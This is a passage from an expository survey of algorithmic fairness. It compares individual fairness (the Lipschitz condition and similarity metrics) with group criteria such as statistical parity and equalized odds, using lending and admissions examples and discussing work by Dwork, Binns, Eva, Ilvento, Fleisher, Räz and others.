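The last lender reaches the limit, but only by favouring the best and worst risks over average ones. The cautious lender's policy in the middle row is sensible but still leaves a gap of 15 percentage points between two groups with the same base rate.

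Dwork and colleagues discuss only statistical parity, but their theorem holds for any two sets of people, *S* and *T*. The theorem limits the gap in equal opportunity if *S* and *T* are the people in each group who would repay, and the gap in predictive equality if they are the people who would default. A lender can therefore be individually fair and far from statistical parity but close to equalized odds, if the metric places the repayers of both groups in similar positions and the defaulters of both groups in similar positions.

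### Imposing parity on groups that differ

Dwork and colleagues give an example in which the metric separates the groups. The protected group is 10% of the population. The metric divides everyone into two tight clusters, one with low credit scores and one with high scores, and the low cluster contains equal numbers of protected people and others. For 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| | Low-credit cluster | High-credit cluster | Total |
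|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other group | 90 | 810 | 900 |

They describe the clusters as very far apart. The low cluster contains 90% of the protected group and 10% of the other group. If the distance between the clusters is 1 and the distances within them are 0, turning one group's distribution into the other's means moving 80% of it a distance of 1, so the Earthmover distance is 0.8. A lender can reach this limit by advertising a good loan to the high cluster and a worse one to the low cluster, so that 10% of protected people and 90% of the others see the good offer. If the clusters were only 0.5 apart, the gap between the groups could not exceed 0.4.

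One could defend this lender because it shows better terms to people who are better able to repay. But a hostile lender could also satisfy the Lipschitz condition while replacing the worse advertisement with an insulting message meant to drive customers away. The lender would then lose 90 of the 100 protected people but only 90 of the 900 others.

Requiring parity would prevent this, at a high price. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the chances of seeing the good offer in the low and high clusters. The Lipschitz condition requires everyone in a cluster to have the same chance, so parity means that

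$$0.9\,p_0+0.1\,p_1=0.1\,p_0+0.9\,p_1,$$

which holds only if *p*₀ = *p*₁. The lender has to ignore credit scores altogether. Dwork and colleagues accept that such a solution is fair, but object that it takes no account of the lender's interests.

Their compromise, called fair affirmative action, keeps parity but requires the Lipschitz condition only within each group, relaxing it between groups. It matches each protected person with a probability distribution over members of the other group. The matching must spread the protected group evenly over the other group, treat similar protected people similarly, and otherwise keep the distances between matched people as short as possible. The lender then solves the usual linear program for the other group only, with a loss function that also counts the losses on the protected people matched to each member. Each protected person receives the average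 treatment of their matches.

In the example, the 10 protected people with high scores are matched with people in the high cluster. The 90 with low scores are each matched with the low cluster with probability 1/9 and with the high cluster with probability 8/9. If the lender still shows the good offer to everyone in the other group who has a high score and to nobody who has a low one, a protected person with a low score has an 8 in 9 chance of seeing it, and 90% of each group sees it. However, the 90 people in the other group with equally low scores have no chance of seeing it. Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of violation. The violation for a protected person is the largest amount by which the difference in treatment between them and any member of the other group exceeds the distance between the two. The average violation across protected people cannot exceed the average distance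 in the matching, and here both are 0.8.

A simpler policy would require parity and drop the condition between groups. Dwork and colleagues prefer the matching because it partly protects against the self-fulfilling prophecy. It pairs strong protected candidates with strong candidates from the other group where possible, so a lender cannot easily favour the weakest protected candidates. They also suggest leaving the lender's losses on protected people out of the calculation, for example if the lender has discriminated against the group in the past.

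Alternatively, they suggest changing the metric. The regulator would look for a new metric as close as possible to the original, but with a small Earthmover distance between the groups. This makes sense if unequal access to resources has kept some people's potential from showing up in the data. One of the strongest members of the protected group should then count as similar to one of the strongest members of the other group, even if their records differ.

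### Correcting predictions after training

Xu and Strohmer study the smallest change to a model's predictions, measured by the average squared change, that makes their distribution the same in both groups. This correction matches people by their rank within their own group. In their example, a college predicts applicants' grade averages, and a man and a woman at the same percentile of their own groups both receive the average of their two predictions.

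Suppose men's predictions average 2.8 and women's 3.2, with the same spread and equal numbers of each. The correction adds 0.2 to every man's prediction and subtracts 0.2 from every woman's. A man and a woman who both had a prediction of 3.2 now have 3.4 and 3.0. If similarity is measured by the original prediction, they were at distance zero, so their new predictions can't differ under any Lipschitz constant. Half the correction would still leave them 0.2 apart. Xu and Strohmer prove that this happens whenever the original distributions differ and the correction can be applied to any prediction from either group. Adding random noise with an average of zero doesn't remove the problem, because the expected predictions still differ.

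The version of individual fairness with two tolerances gives a different result. It requires people within ε of each other to get predictions within δ of each other. If the correction moves nobody by more than *L*, two people who started within ε of each other end up at most ε + 2*L* apart. Full correction is therefore compatible with the requirement if

$$L\le\frac{\delta-\epsilon}{2}.$$

In the grades example, *L* is 0.2, so δ has to exceed ε by at least 0.4. If δ exceeds ε by 0.2, the college can make only half the correction.

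Xu and Strohmer applied this to 20,454 American law students, comparing white and non-white students and predicting their grades by linear regression. They estimated *L* at 0.959, so the full correction is guaranteed only if δ exceeds ε by about 1.92. A margin 30% as large guarantees the first 30% of the correction. These figures are probably pessimistic, because *L* comes from an upper bound on the worst possible shift, and nobody checked how many similar students the correction separated.

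The incompatibility theorem shows only that the most accurate way of equalising the distributions, and every partial version of it, breaks the Lipschitz condition. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite it for the broader claim that individual and group fairness cannot hold together except in trivial cases. For a yes-or-no decision, parity requires equal average chances, not equal distributions of chances. The lender above who sets each applicant's chance of a loan equal to the probability of repaying meets both parity and the Lipschitz condition without a lottery.

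The theorem also depends on a metric that ignores group membership. Xu and Strohmer call this absolute similarity and contrast it with relative similarity, which compares people's positions within their own groups. By relative similarity, the man with 3.2 is 0.4 above the average for men and the woman with 3.2 is average for women, so they are 0.4 apart. Their corrected predictions also differ by 0.4, so the Lipschitz condition holds.

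### Is the conflict one of principle?

Binns argues that individual and group fairness do not express opposing principles, and that the real disagreement is about whether disparities between groups come from personal choices or from unjust structures. People usually associate individual fairness with consistency, Aristotle's idea of treating like cases alike, and group fairness with egalitarianism. Binns denies that these can be separated, because consistency requires nothing specific until somebody decides which differences between people matter, and that is a question about justice.

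Egalitarian theories offer ways to decide which people count as similar. Luck egalitarians, for example, hold that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose. A college that accepts this might rate an applicant who took an exam in a second language above a native speaker with the same score. Its individual similarity metric would then express an egalitarian judgement. Conversely, to remove the influence of luck from decisions is to treat people alike when they differ only in their luck, which is a form of consistency.

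The next step in the argument concerns the causes of disparities. Suppose a bank finds that women have repaid less often than men. Perhaps clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines, or women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. If the bank considers these causes unjust, it can adjust women's records in the similarity metric or require statistical parity. If it believes that the difference comes from personal choices, it can leave the metric alone or require equal calibration, meaning that a score corresponds to the same probability of repayment in both groups. Binns sets out the pairings like this:

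| Assumed cause of the disparity | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Unadjusted metric | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

An unadjusted metric conflicts with statistical parity because the two assume different reasons why the groups' records differ. Two group criteria can conflict for the same reason, as calibration and equal false positive rates did in the COMPAS case. Binns concludes that a decision-maker should first settle what kind of injustice is present, and will then usually not need to trade one family of measures against the other. A man who loses a loan to a woman with a weaker record could complain under either measure in the bottom row, but his real objection would be to the bank's view of why the records differ.

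This account explains well why people disagree, and it fits the mathematics in one respect, because adjusting the metric can reduce the Earthmover distance and so bring individual fairness closer to parity. But two measures that share an assumption are not necessarily equivalent, so a bank that has settled its view of the causes may still have to choose between them. Adding the same number of points to every protected applicant's score equalises the averages, but the Earthmover distance remains positive if the scores have different spreads. In the earlier example of the cautious lender, the two groups have equal averages but acceptance rates of 15% and 0%. In the top row of the table, a score can be equally calibrated for both groups, but if the lender applies a sharp cut-off to it, the Lipschitz condition fails for people on either side.

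The assumptions are also harder to combine in a group criterion. If a college thinks disadvantage explains half of a 100-point gap in test scores, it can add 50 points to the disadvantaged group's scores in an individual fairness metric. Exact parity does not allow this kind of partial adjustment, although the college could tolerate a chosen gap in acceptance rates. Binns acknowledges that the causes are hard to agree on in practice, and that people may reasonably question a decision-maker's authority to settle them.

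### Base rate tracking

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, accepts the principle behind individual fairness, that any difference in treatment must be justified by a relevant difference at least as large, but argues that it belongs at the level of groups. Eva's own criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. A Lipschitz condition for groups would only require the difference in scores to be no greater than the difference in base rates. Base rate tracking also requires it to be no smaller.

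If an acceptance counts as a score of 1 and a refusal as 0, the average scores for the bank in the original table of 200 applicants are its acceptance rates, 18% and 30%. These are 12 percentage points apart, while the base rates are 30 points apart, so the gap in average scores is smaller than base rate tracking requires. Eva and three co-authors have proved that base rate tracking is incompatible with equalized odds in non-trivial cases. For accept-or-refuse decisions, equalized odds makes the gap in acceptance rates equal to the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR), so the two gaps can be equal only if the base rates are the same or the classifier makes no mistakes.

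Eva's case for the group version has two main premises. The first is that groups have an internal statistical structure and individuals do not. Base rates determine how similar two groups are for a given prediction, but Eva sees no principled way to measure how similar two people are. The second is that group criteria are "at least as powerful" at detecting the kinds of unfairness that individual fairness was meant to prevent. Eva checks this against six practices that Dwork and colleagues list. Four are open discrimination, discrimination through a proxy, redlining, and cutting off business with a population in which the protected group is over-represented. Eva argues that base rate tracking detects these four about as well as the Lipschitz condition does. Base rate tracking misses them if the base rates differ enough, as does the Lipschitz condition if the metric places the groups far apart.

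The remaining two, the self-fulfilling prophecy and reverse tokenism, are harder for Eva. In reverse tokenism, a firm rejects a qualified member of the majority so that it can point to that person when protected applicants complain. If a bank swaps the scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group, the group's average does not change, so base rate tracking does not detect the swap. The Lipschitz condition can detect it, given a suitable metric. Eva replies that no such metric is available, that a swap within a group is not necessarily an injustice to the group, and that other group criteria will reveal swaps on a realistic scale.

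That last reply works for some swaps. Suppose a bank would accept 18 of the 20 protected applicants who would repay and none of the 80 who would default. If it swaps 8 of those repayers for 8 defaulters, its acceptance rate is still 18%, but its true positive rate falls from 90% to 50%. This violates equal opportunity, provided that the bank still accepts 90% of repayers in the other group. But if the bank instead swaps a well-qualified applicant who would repay for a badly qualified one who would also repay, none of the eight counts changes, so no combination of the six group criteria can detect the swap. Group criteria therefore miss some unfairness on the list that the Lipschitz condition can detect, although Eva is right that this advantage depends on having a defensible metric.

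Neither approach makes the other redundant. The cautious lender treats applicants with similar true probabilities of repaying similarly, but it violates base rate tracking because its acceptance rates differ between groups with the same base rate. Base rates also involve a judgement of the kind Binns describes. If past discrimination has lowered a group's repayment rate, base rate tracking requires that group's scores to be lower too. Eva answers that a prediction can be fair even if the conditions behind it are not, and that a lender can still give disadvantaged applicants preferential treatment when it turns scores into decisions.

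### What experiments have found

Some researchers have improved group fairness and measured the effect on individual fairness. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) reports that when Zhou applied a procedure for removing disparate impact to the Adult dataset, individual fairness fell. Adult contains US census records that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

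Improving group fairness can require only a small loss of individual fairness. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, link people in a network that encodes fairness requirements and adjust the data to respect the links. They measured individual fairness by consistency, which depends on how far each person's prediction is from the average for their five nearest neighbours. On the Adult data, their method reduced the parity gap by 33% while lowering accuracy by 4% and consistency by 1%. On the COMPAS data, it reduced the gap by up to 33% with almost no change in consistency.

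Consistency is an average over everyone, however, so a small change in it can hide large changes for a few people. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can obscure individual unfairness. They also measured similarity by Euclidean distance without adjusting for disadvantage, so in Binns's terms they tested parity against the metric most likely to conflict with it. Research on combining the two kinds of fairness also uses a narrow range of data. Benítez-Peña and colleagues found that the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets each appeared in about a fifth of the studies they surveyed.

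Zuo and Khalili instead enforced individual fairness with random cut-offs and measured the parity gap. On the law school data, the groups' acceptance rates differed by 0.443 with a fixed cut-off. The random cut-off that lowered the worst pair's ratio from 3.16 to 0.56 raised this gap slightly, to 0.476. At the strictest setting, the gap fell to 0.350. Zuo and Khalili concluded that there was no clear correlation between individual fairness and the parity gap.

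The Earthmover theorem helps explain this pattern. If the treatment of two people may differ by at most *K* times the distance between them, the parity gap can be at most *K* times the Earthmover distance between the groups. Lowering *K* from 3.16 to 0.56 lowers this limit, but the actual gap can still rise if it started well below the limit. Stricter individual fairness must narrow the gap only when *K* is small enough to bring the limit below the existing gap.

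## Choosing the similarity metric, and whether similar treatment is enough

A lender cannot apply the Lipschitz condition without a similarity metric, and the older maxim behind it, "treat like cases alike", has the same gap. Aristotle held that justice means giving equal things to equal people, but added that deciding what they must be equal in is difficult. His example in the *Politics* is that the best flutes should go to the best players, not to people of the best birth. The legal scholar Peter Westen based an objection on this gap in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). No two people are alike in every way, so the maxim must refer to cases that are alike in the ways that matter. Knowing which ways matter requires a rule for how to treat people with given characteristics. Anyone who has such a rule can apply it directly, so the maxim adds nothing. If the rule is to lend to everyone who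 would repay, two such applicants get loans because of the rule, not because they resemble each other.

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) finds the same problem in the modern definition and compares it with a difficulty that legal theorists have noticed about courts. Judges may agree that identical cases deserve identical verdicts, but the parties are usually arguing about whether two cases are identical.

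Westen's charge does not fit the Lipschitz condition perfectly, because his rule prescribes a treatment for each person, while a metric only limits how far two people's treatments may differ. The condition therefore adds something to the metric, since it rules out some lending policies and leaves lenders to choose among the rest. But it does not supply the metric, which still has to come from another source.

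### Building a metric from an arbiter's answers

Few people could write a formula for the similarity of two loan applicants, but many could judge which of two applicants is closer to a third. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, builds a metric from such judgements. They come from a human arbiter who is fair-minded, knows the field and answers honestly, but need not explain the answers. For some questions, the arbiter says only whether applicant *a* is closer to *b* or to *c*. For others, the arbiter gives the distance between two applicants as a number from 0 to 1. Ilvento assumes that people find numerical questions much harder to answer consistently, so the method uses as few of them as possible.

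The method also exploits an asymmetry in the Lipschitz condition. If the bank overestimates a distance, it may treat two people more differently than it should. If it underestimates the distance, it only has to be stricter than necessary. Distances that are never too large therefore keep the guarantee intact, and Ilvento calls a set of them a submetric. One way to get a submetric is to choose a reference person *r* and compare how far everyone is from *r*:

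$$d_r(x,y)=|d(r,x)-d(r,y)|.$$

By the triangle inequality, this never exceeds the true distance *d*(*x*, *y*).

Suppose there are eight applicants and the bank tolerates an error of α = 0.1. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The arbiter answers comparison questions until the eight applicants are in order of their distance from *r*.
2. The arbiter gives numerical distances for the nearest and farthest applicants, say 0.05 and 0.58.
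3. These differ by more than 0.1, so the procedure splits the list in half and asks for the missing end points. The nearer half runs from 0.05 to 0.13 and the farther half from 0.50 to 0.58. Neither range is wider than 0.1, so the splitting stops.
4. Everyone in a half gets the distance of its nearest member, 0.05 or 0.50. The estimated distance between two applicants is then 0 within a half and 0.45 across halves.

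Four numerical answers replace the 28 needed to ask about every pair. The estimate of 0.45 may be slightly too large, since applicants at 0.13 and 0.50 could be only 0.37 apart. Ilvento proves that an estimate is never too large by more than α, so subtracting α from every estimate removes any overestimate. For *N* applicants, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to *N* log *N*, while the number of numerical questions grows only with log *N* or 1/α, whichever is larger.

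With a single reference person, two applicants who are both 0.2 from *r* have an estimated distance of 0, even though they could be up to 0.4 apart. Ilvento therefore uses several reference people and takes the largest estimate for each pair, which is still never an overestimate. Choosing them at random works well if most people have many close neighbours. If at least 10% of the population lies within a small distance γ of each person in some large subset, about 53 random reference people are enough, with 95% probability, to estimate every distance involving that subset to within 2γ. To cover applicants whom the arbiter has never seen, the method trains a set of classifiers to predict whether a person is closer to *r* than a given threshold, though Ilvento has to assume that such classifiers can be learned.

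These theorems about an ideal arbiter establish how many questions would be enough, but not whether real loan officers would answer them consistently. The main version assumes that all arbiters agree and never change their minds, though a relaxed version allows imprecise numbers and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide.

### Pairwise judgements and auditors

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, replace numerical distances with judges' answers about which people are equally deserving. They record the answers as a fairness graph, which links every such pair. An academic recruiter may know, for example, that good researchers in programming languages usually have fewer citations than equally good ones in machine learning. The recruiter can link equally good researchers from the two fields without having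 to state how many citations in one field are equivalent to one in the other.

Sometimes judges cannot compare people across groups, or prejudice might distort the comparison. In that case they rank people within each group, and the method links those at the same level, such as the top tenth of men and the top tenth of women. Judges who find a long list hard to rank can compare two people at a time. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical tool, then gives each person *i* a score *s*<sub>*i*</sub> so that

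$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

fits the judges' answers as closely as possible. The scores provide a ranking, and the difference between two scores could itself serve as a distance.

An algorithm then computes new features for everyone, keeping people with similar records close together and bringing linked people closer. Any ordinary classifier can use these features. The judges need to assess only a sample of the training data, not new applicants.

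Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS and on data about violent neighbourhoods, and report that it largely achieved both individual and group fairness. When the links come from rankings within groups, individual fairness contributes to group fairness, because every link joins members of different groups and treating linked people alike brings the groups' acceptance rates closer together. Using such links assumes that the groups are equally deserving overall. In the original loan example, 20% of protected applicants and 50% of the others would repay. Even if judges ranked both groups perfectly, the applicants 30% of the way down each list would be linked, although the protected applicant would default and the other would repay. Whether linking them is a mistake or a fair correction depends on why the groups' repayment rates differ.

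Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) learn a metric from data. According to Fleisher, their two methods can use human feedback, hand-picked groups of similar people, or invented examples that deserve the same treatment as real ones.

Other researchers ask auditors to point out unfair decisions instead of constructing a metric. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) describes how this approach has developed. One version lets different auditors serve at different times and requires each to report only one violation, if there are any. The auditors' judgments of similarity don't have to form a metric in the mathematical sense. A later version resolves disagreements between auditors by majority vote.

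In practice, many researchers use none of these methods. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, complain that practitioners often adopt whatever distance is easily available without arguing that it suits the task. Some use the classifier's own output layer as a stand-in for the metric. This makes the test nearly circular, because two people then count as similar when the classifier scores them similarly.

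### A college that rejects everyone

Fleisher raises four objections to individual fairness as a definition of fairness, or as the only test for it. The simplest is that a system can treat similar people similarly and still be unfair. For example, an admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant treats similar applicants similarly, because it treats everyone the same, but applicants who would have succeeded at college can rightly complain of unfairness. Another counterexample is any arbitrary change that harms everyone equally, such as adding the same number of points to every defendant's risk score. Similar treatment is therefore at most a necessary condition for fairness.

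One reply is that rejecting everyone is wrong, perhaps because it is unjust or harmful, but not unfair. Fleisher answers that on some influential views justice is fairness, and that treating people fairly includes being able to justify the treatment to them. Even if the reply saved the definition, the definition would be less useful, because a fair system could still be plainly impermissible.

A better reply is that Dwork and colleagues never used the condition alone, but as a limit on a decision-maker who is trying to minimise losses. A college that wants good students will not reject every applicant. This works as long as the college's interests roughly match those of good applicants, but it gives no protection against an institution that gains by refusing people.

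*Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) proposes a criterion that such an institution would fail. It compares each decision with the one an auditor would have made about the same person, and allows a difference of at most ε. An auditor who would lend to anyone with no debts and reasonable collateral would object if the bank refused all such people. The paper also connects this criterion to individual fairness by proving that if the auditor's decisions about any two similar people differ by at most δ, the decisions of a bank that meets the criterion differ by at most 2ε + δ.

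Other cases suggest that similar treatment is not even necessary for fairness. Fleisher cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a strict version of the principle would forbid sharp age limits, such as a minimum driving age. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) argues that requiring similar treatment can harm the people it is meant to protect when they want different things. Suppose two equally qualified nurses apply to a hospital, one wanting day shifts and the other night shifts. Giving both what they want breaks the Lipschitz condition, while giving them equal chances of each shift satisfies it but leaves both worse off.

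### Judges who share a bias

Fleisher next objects to metrics that come from human judgement. Psychologists have found that people have systematic biases, including racial and gender biases they may not be aware of. Averaging many judges' answers removes random errors but not a bias the judges share. A metric learned from their answers can therefore contain the same bias, and a classifier that satisfies the metric will appear fair.

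For example, suppose 100 judges each overstate the distance between men and women with identical records by 0.1 on average, with independent random errors of about 0.2. Averaging their judgments reduces the random error to about 0.02, but the overstatement of 0.1 remains. A bank that uses the average can then give a woman a chance of a loan 10 percentage points lower than that of a man with the same record.

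Ilvento had already suggested a check for implicit bias in learning similarity metrics, although Fleisher knew of no work in that area that explicitly considered it. The system asks the arbiter whether a sensitive attribute, such as gender, should affect a particular judgement. If the arbiter says no, other arbiters judge the same case with the attribute removed or changed, and a different result is a sign of bias. Ilvento admits that this is not a complete solution, and it would miss proxies for gender that remained in the file.

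It also matters how several arbiters' answers are combined. Ilvento mentions taking either the smallest or the largest of their distances for each pair of people. Taking the smallest means the bank must treat a man and a woman alike if even one arbiter sees that they are equally qualified, whereas taking the largest lets one prejudiced arbiter remove that requirement. The smallest is safer, but it fails if every arbiter has the same bias.

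Fleisher proposes using group criteria as well, because they can reveal biases that show up only in aggregate. In the example, a consistent penalty of 10 percentage points for women would be hard to see in any one pair but obvious in the acceptance rates.

### Moral judgements come first

The third objection, which resembles Westen's, is that individual fairness cannot define fairness without circularity. The metric should count only differences between people that are fair to count, and deciding which these are already requires a judgement about fairness.

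Fleisher illustrates this with two universities that both want students who will succeed. One trains its system on past decisions that favoured white applicants, so the system learns to favour them too. Its predictions are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The other university adds points to black applicants' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. For each university there is a metric under which its system satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so distinguishing between the systems requires a moral judgement about how each uses race.

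For the same reason, a metric built for another purpose may not be suitable. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a similarity metric might come from a system for comparing cardiology patients, but Fleisher doubts that such a system would include the necessary judgements about fairness.

The best answer is to stop claiming that the condition defines fairness and defend it as a way of collecting moral judgements and applying them consistently. Fleisher calls this reply promising. It also fits Dwork and colleagues' plan for a public metric. A bank that publishes its metric commits itself before it knows who will apply, and anyone can then check whether it kept to the metric. This is useful even though the metric's moral content comes from elsewhere. Group criteria also depend on moral judgements, since someone has to decide which groups and which errors matter.

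### Values without a common scale

Fleisher's last objection is that for some tasks no accurate metric can exist. An admissions committee has to choose between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee cannot decide. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320. If the two had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points should make Claire the better choice, but the committee could reasonably remain undecided. Philosophers call this insensitivity to sweetening, and many take it as a sign that the values involved are incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale.

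To show that this rules out a metric, Fleisher compares everyone with an ideal applicant, *A*. Let *B* be Bridget, *C* be Claire and *C*⁺ be Claire with the higher score. Since the committee cannot choose between Bridget and Claire either before or after the retake, Fleisher sets

$$d(A,B)=d(A,C)\quad\text{and}\quad d(A,B)=d(A,C^+).$$

But the retake brings Claire closer to the ideal, so *d*(*A*, *C*⁺) < *d*(*A*, *C*), which contradicts the two equations.

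The example does not support the equations. It is meant to show that being unable to choose between two people does not make them equally good, so it gives no reason to place them at equal distances from the ideal. The objection still identifies a real difficulty, because a metric needs a way to weigh charity work against science prizes, and the committee does not have one.

One possible reply uses Ilvento's point that underestimates are safe. The committee could agree on a range of reasonable exchange rates and use the smallest distance that any of them gives. Suppose merit is *w* times service plus (1 − *w*) times academic record, and the committee accepts any *w* from 0.3 to 0.7. Bridget has 1 for service and 0 for academic record. Claire has 0 for service and 1 for academic record, which rises to 1.05 after the retake. Their merit is equal at *w* = 0.5 before the retake and at *w* ≈ 0.51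 after it, so the smallest distance between them is 0 in both cases. The smallest distance between the old and new versions of Claire is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, at *w* = 0.7.

These numbers represent the committee's attitude without contradiction. They violate the triangle inequality, but the definition of individual fairness does not require it. When the college applies the condition, however, Claire must have the same chance as Bridget both before and after the retake, so her better score cannot help her unless it helps Bridget too. Fleisher considers replacing the metric with a partial ordering, which leaves some people unranked, and notes a similar problem, because Bridget and both versions of Claire would have to count as tied.

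None of the four objections shows that the condition is useless. Fleisher concludes that a clear violation is evidence of unfairness and that compliance is evidence of fairness, though other evidence, such as an unexpected gap between groups, can outweigh it. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* argues that the main problems with statistical fairness criteria also come from treating them as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness.

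### Rearranging scores without breaking the condition

*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2023) shows that a classifier can satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still harm one group more than another. Gerrymandering here means changing a classifier so that it still satisfies one fairness measure but does worse on another. Räz considers systems that give each person a score, and measures the difference in treatment between two people by the difference in their scores. If the original scores satisfy the condition, new scores also satisfy it as long as no two people's scores are farther apart than before.

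The simplest such change is to lower everyone's score by the same amount. Suppose a firm hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, and many members of the protected group score between 0.5 and 0.6. Lowering all scores by slightly more than 0.1 excludes them. Räz concedes that this works only if the threshold stays at 0.5. If an auditor applies the condition to hiring decisions instead of scores, the threshold also tends to violate it, so the example partly depends on testing the wrong stage.

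A folding map is more troubling. It leaves scores below an interval alone, reverses the scores inside it and lowers everything above it to fit. For an interval from *t* to *t*′, the new score is

$$\varphi(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x<t\\ 2t-x & \text{if } t\le x\le t'\\ x-2(t'-t) & \text{if } x>t'.\end{cases}$$

Folding the interval from 0.5 to 0.6 gives:

| Original score | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
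|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after folding | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Folding places an applicant with a score of 0.58 below one with 0.52, although no two applicants' scores end up further apart than before. Suppose half of the protected group and a fifth of the other group are spread evenly over the interval, and a fifth of each group scores above it. Folding then lowers the protected group's average by 0.09 and the other group's by 0.06. It also ranks some of the protected group's weaker candidates above its stronger ones, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues wanted their condition to prevent.

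Räz also considers local contractions, which give everyone in the interval the same score and close the gap by moving the scores on either side inwards. If everyone in the interval gets 0.5, the two averages fall by 0.045 and 0.03, half as much as before. But a contraction never puts a weaker candidate above a stronger one, so checking the ranking would not detect it. It could also happen by accident, when somebody rescales scores for an unrelated reason.

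Such attacks work only when one group is concentrated in a particular range of scores, and they make predictions less accurate. The Earthmover theorem still limits the difference between the groups' averages, so the condition protects a group well only when its members resemble everyone else. Räz recommends adding group criteria and, where the order of candidates matters, a requirement to preserve it.

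### When everyone is different

Räz's other main result concerns the choice of features. Suppose each applicant's file includes something unique, such as a fingerprint or a DNA sequence, and the metric puts any two people who differ in any respect at distance 1. Total variation is at most 1, so every classifier satisfies the condition. If the metric instead puts everyone at distance 0, the bank must treat all applicants identically.

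Räz extends the result to a metric that depends on outcomes. Under this metric, two people must get the same treatment only if they have exactly the same probability of each true outcome, such as repaying. With detailed data, few people have identical probabilities, so the condition again rules out very little.

This gives Westen's charge a mathematical form, but detailed data alone do not make the condition empty. A metric can give fingerprints no weight, and Räz agrees that what matters is how much weight it gives to features that set individuals apart. The practical danger is that a bank could argue for counting many small, defensible differences until hardly any two applicants count as similar.

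Räz also uses the result against Binns, who held that individual fairness measures do not truly treat people as individuals. Räz argues that, with a sufficiently detailed set of features, the condition distinguishes each person from every other and becomes a form of individualised justice. This claims too much, because although the condition would then allow a bank to study each applicant separately, it would also allow the bank to refuse everyone from one neighbourhood without reading their applications.

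In a 2022 preprint of the same paper, Räz proposed an ideal called Leibniz fairness, which specifies the right probability of each outcome for every person in a finite population, after weighing all their individual features and group memberships. The ideal fixes every prediction, so it leaves no room for gerrymandering. But it provides no test for an actual classifier, and the probabilities have to be worked out again if even one new applicant arrives.

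### Finite evidence and a direction

Ben-David and colleagues conclude that fairness always involves comparison. They consider an applicant whom a college rejects and who then graduates with distinction from a similar institution. They suggest that this may show only that the college made a mistake. The applicant has a better case that the college was unfair after finding a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades and test scores. On their view, if a population contains only one kind of person, no decision about anyone in it can be unfair.

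In their account, a fairness criterion is individual if there is some number *k* such that, whenever a classifier is unfair, a set of at most *k* people is enough to prove it. Any other classifier that treats these people as the first one did must also count as unfair, whoever else is in the population. For the Lipschitz condition, *k* is 2, because a violation always involves two people whose treatment differs by more than the distance between them.

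Group criteria do not have this property. If a bank accepts 20 of 100 protected applicants and 50 of 100 others, it violates statistical parity. If another 60 protected applicants then arrive and the bank accepts them all, it has accepted 80 of 160 protected applicants, the same rate as for the others. The violation disappears even though the decisions for the original applicants have not changed.

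Ben-David and colleagues also require unfairness to have a direction, meaning that the criterion must identify who in the evidence was mistreated. The Lipschitz condition identifies a pair but not a victim. Meritocratic fairness, which forbids preferring a less qualified person to a more qualified one, does identify a victim. They classify the main criteria as follows:

| Criterion | Finite evidence | Identifies who was mistreated | Uses true outcomes |
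|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz condition | Yes | No | No |
| Fairness graph | Yes | No | No |
| Meritocratic fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Statistical parity | No | No | No |
| Equalized odds | No | No | Yes |
| Equal opportunity | No | Yes | Yes |

They suggest requiring convexity, which means that a bank that accepts several applicants must also accept anyone whose features lie between theirs. With two features, such as income and savings, three accepted applicants form a triangle. If the bank refuses a fourth applicant inside it, those four people are enough to prove a violation. With *n* features, *n* + 2 people are always enough. Unlike the Lipschitz condition, convexity allows a cut-off, because everyone between two accepted credit scores is also above the cut-off. It also needs no metric, though somebody still has to choose the features.

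This answers the objections only partly. Under Ben-David and colleagues' definition, the college that rejects everyone makes wrong decisions but not unfair ones, because nobody got better treatment. The rejected applicants still have a complaint, but it needs a non-comparative standard. The framework does not supply the moral judgements that a metric needs, and its creators acknowledge that it cannot show whether a criterion suits a particular problem. It also does not remove the judges' biases, but it gives people a specific pair to argue about, and Ilvento expects disagreements over specific cases to be easier to settle than abstract ones.

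Using an order helps more with incommensurable values, because the order can be partial and leave Bridget and Claire unranked. It also detects Räz's folding map, since the applicant who started with 0.58 can object that the one who started with 0.52 is now preferred. It does not detect a uniform shift, which preserves the order, and a ban on preferring weaker candidates still allows a contraction that makes them equal to stronger ones.

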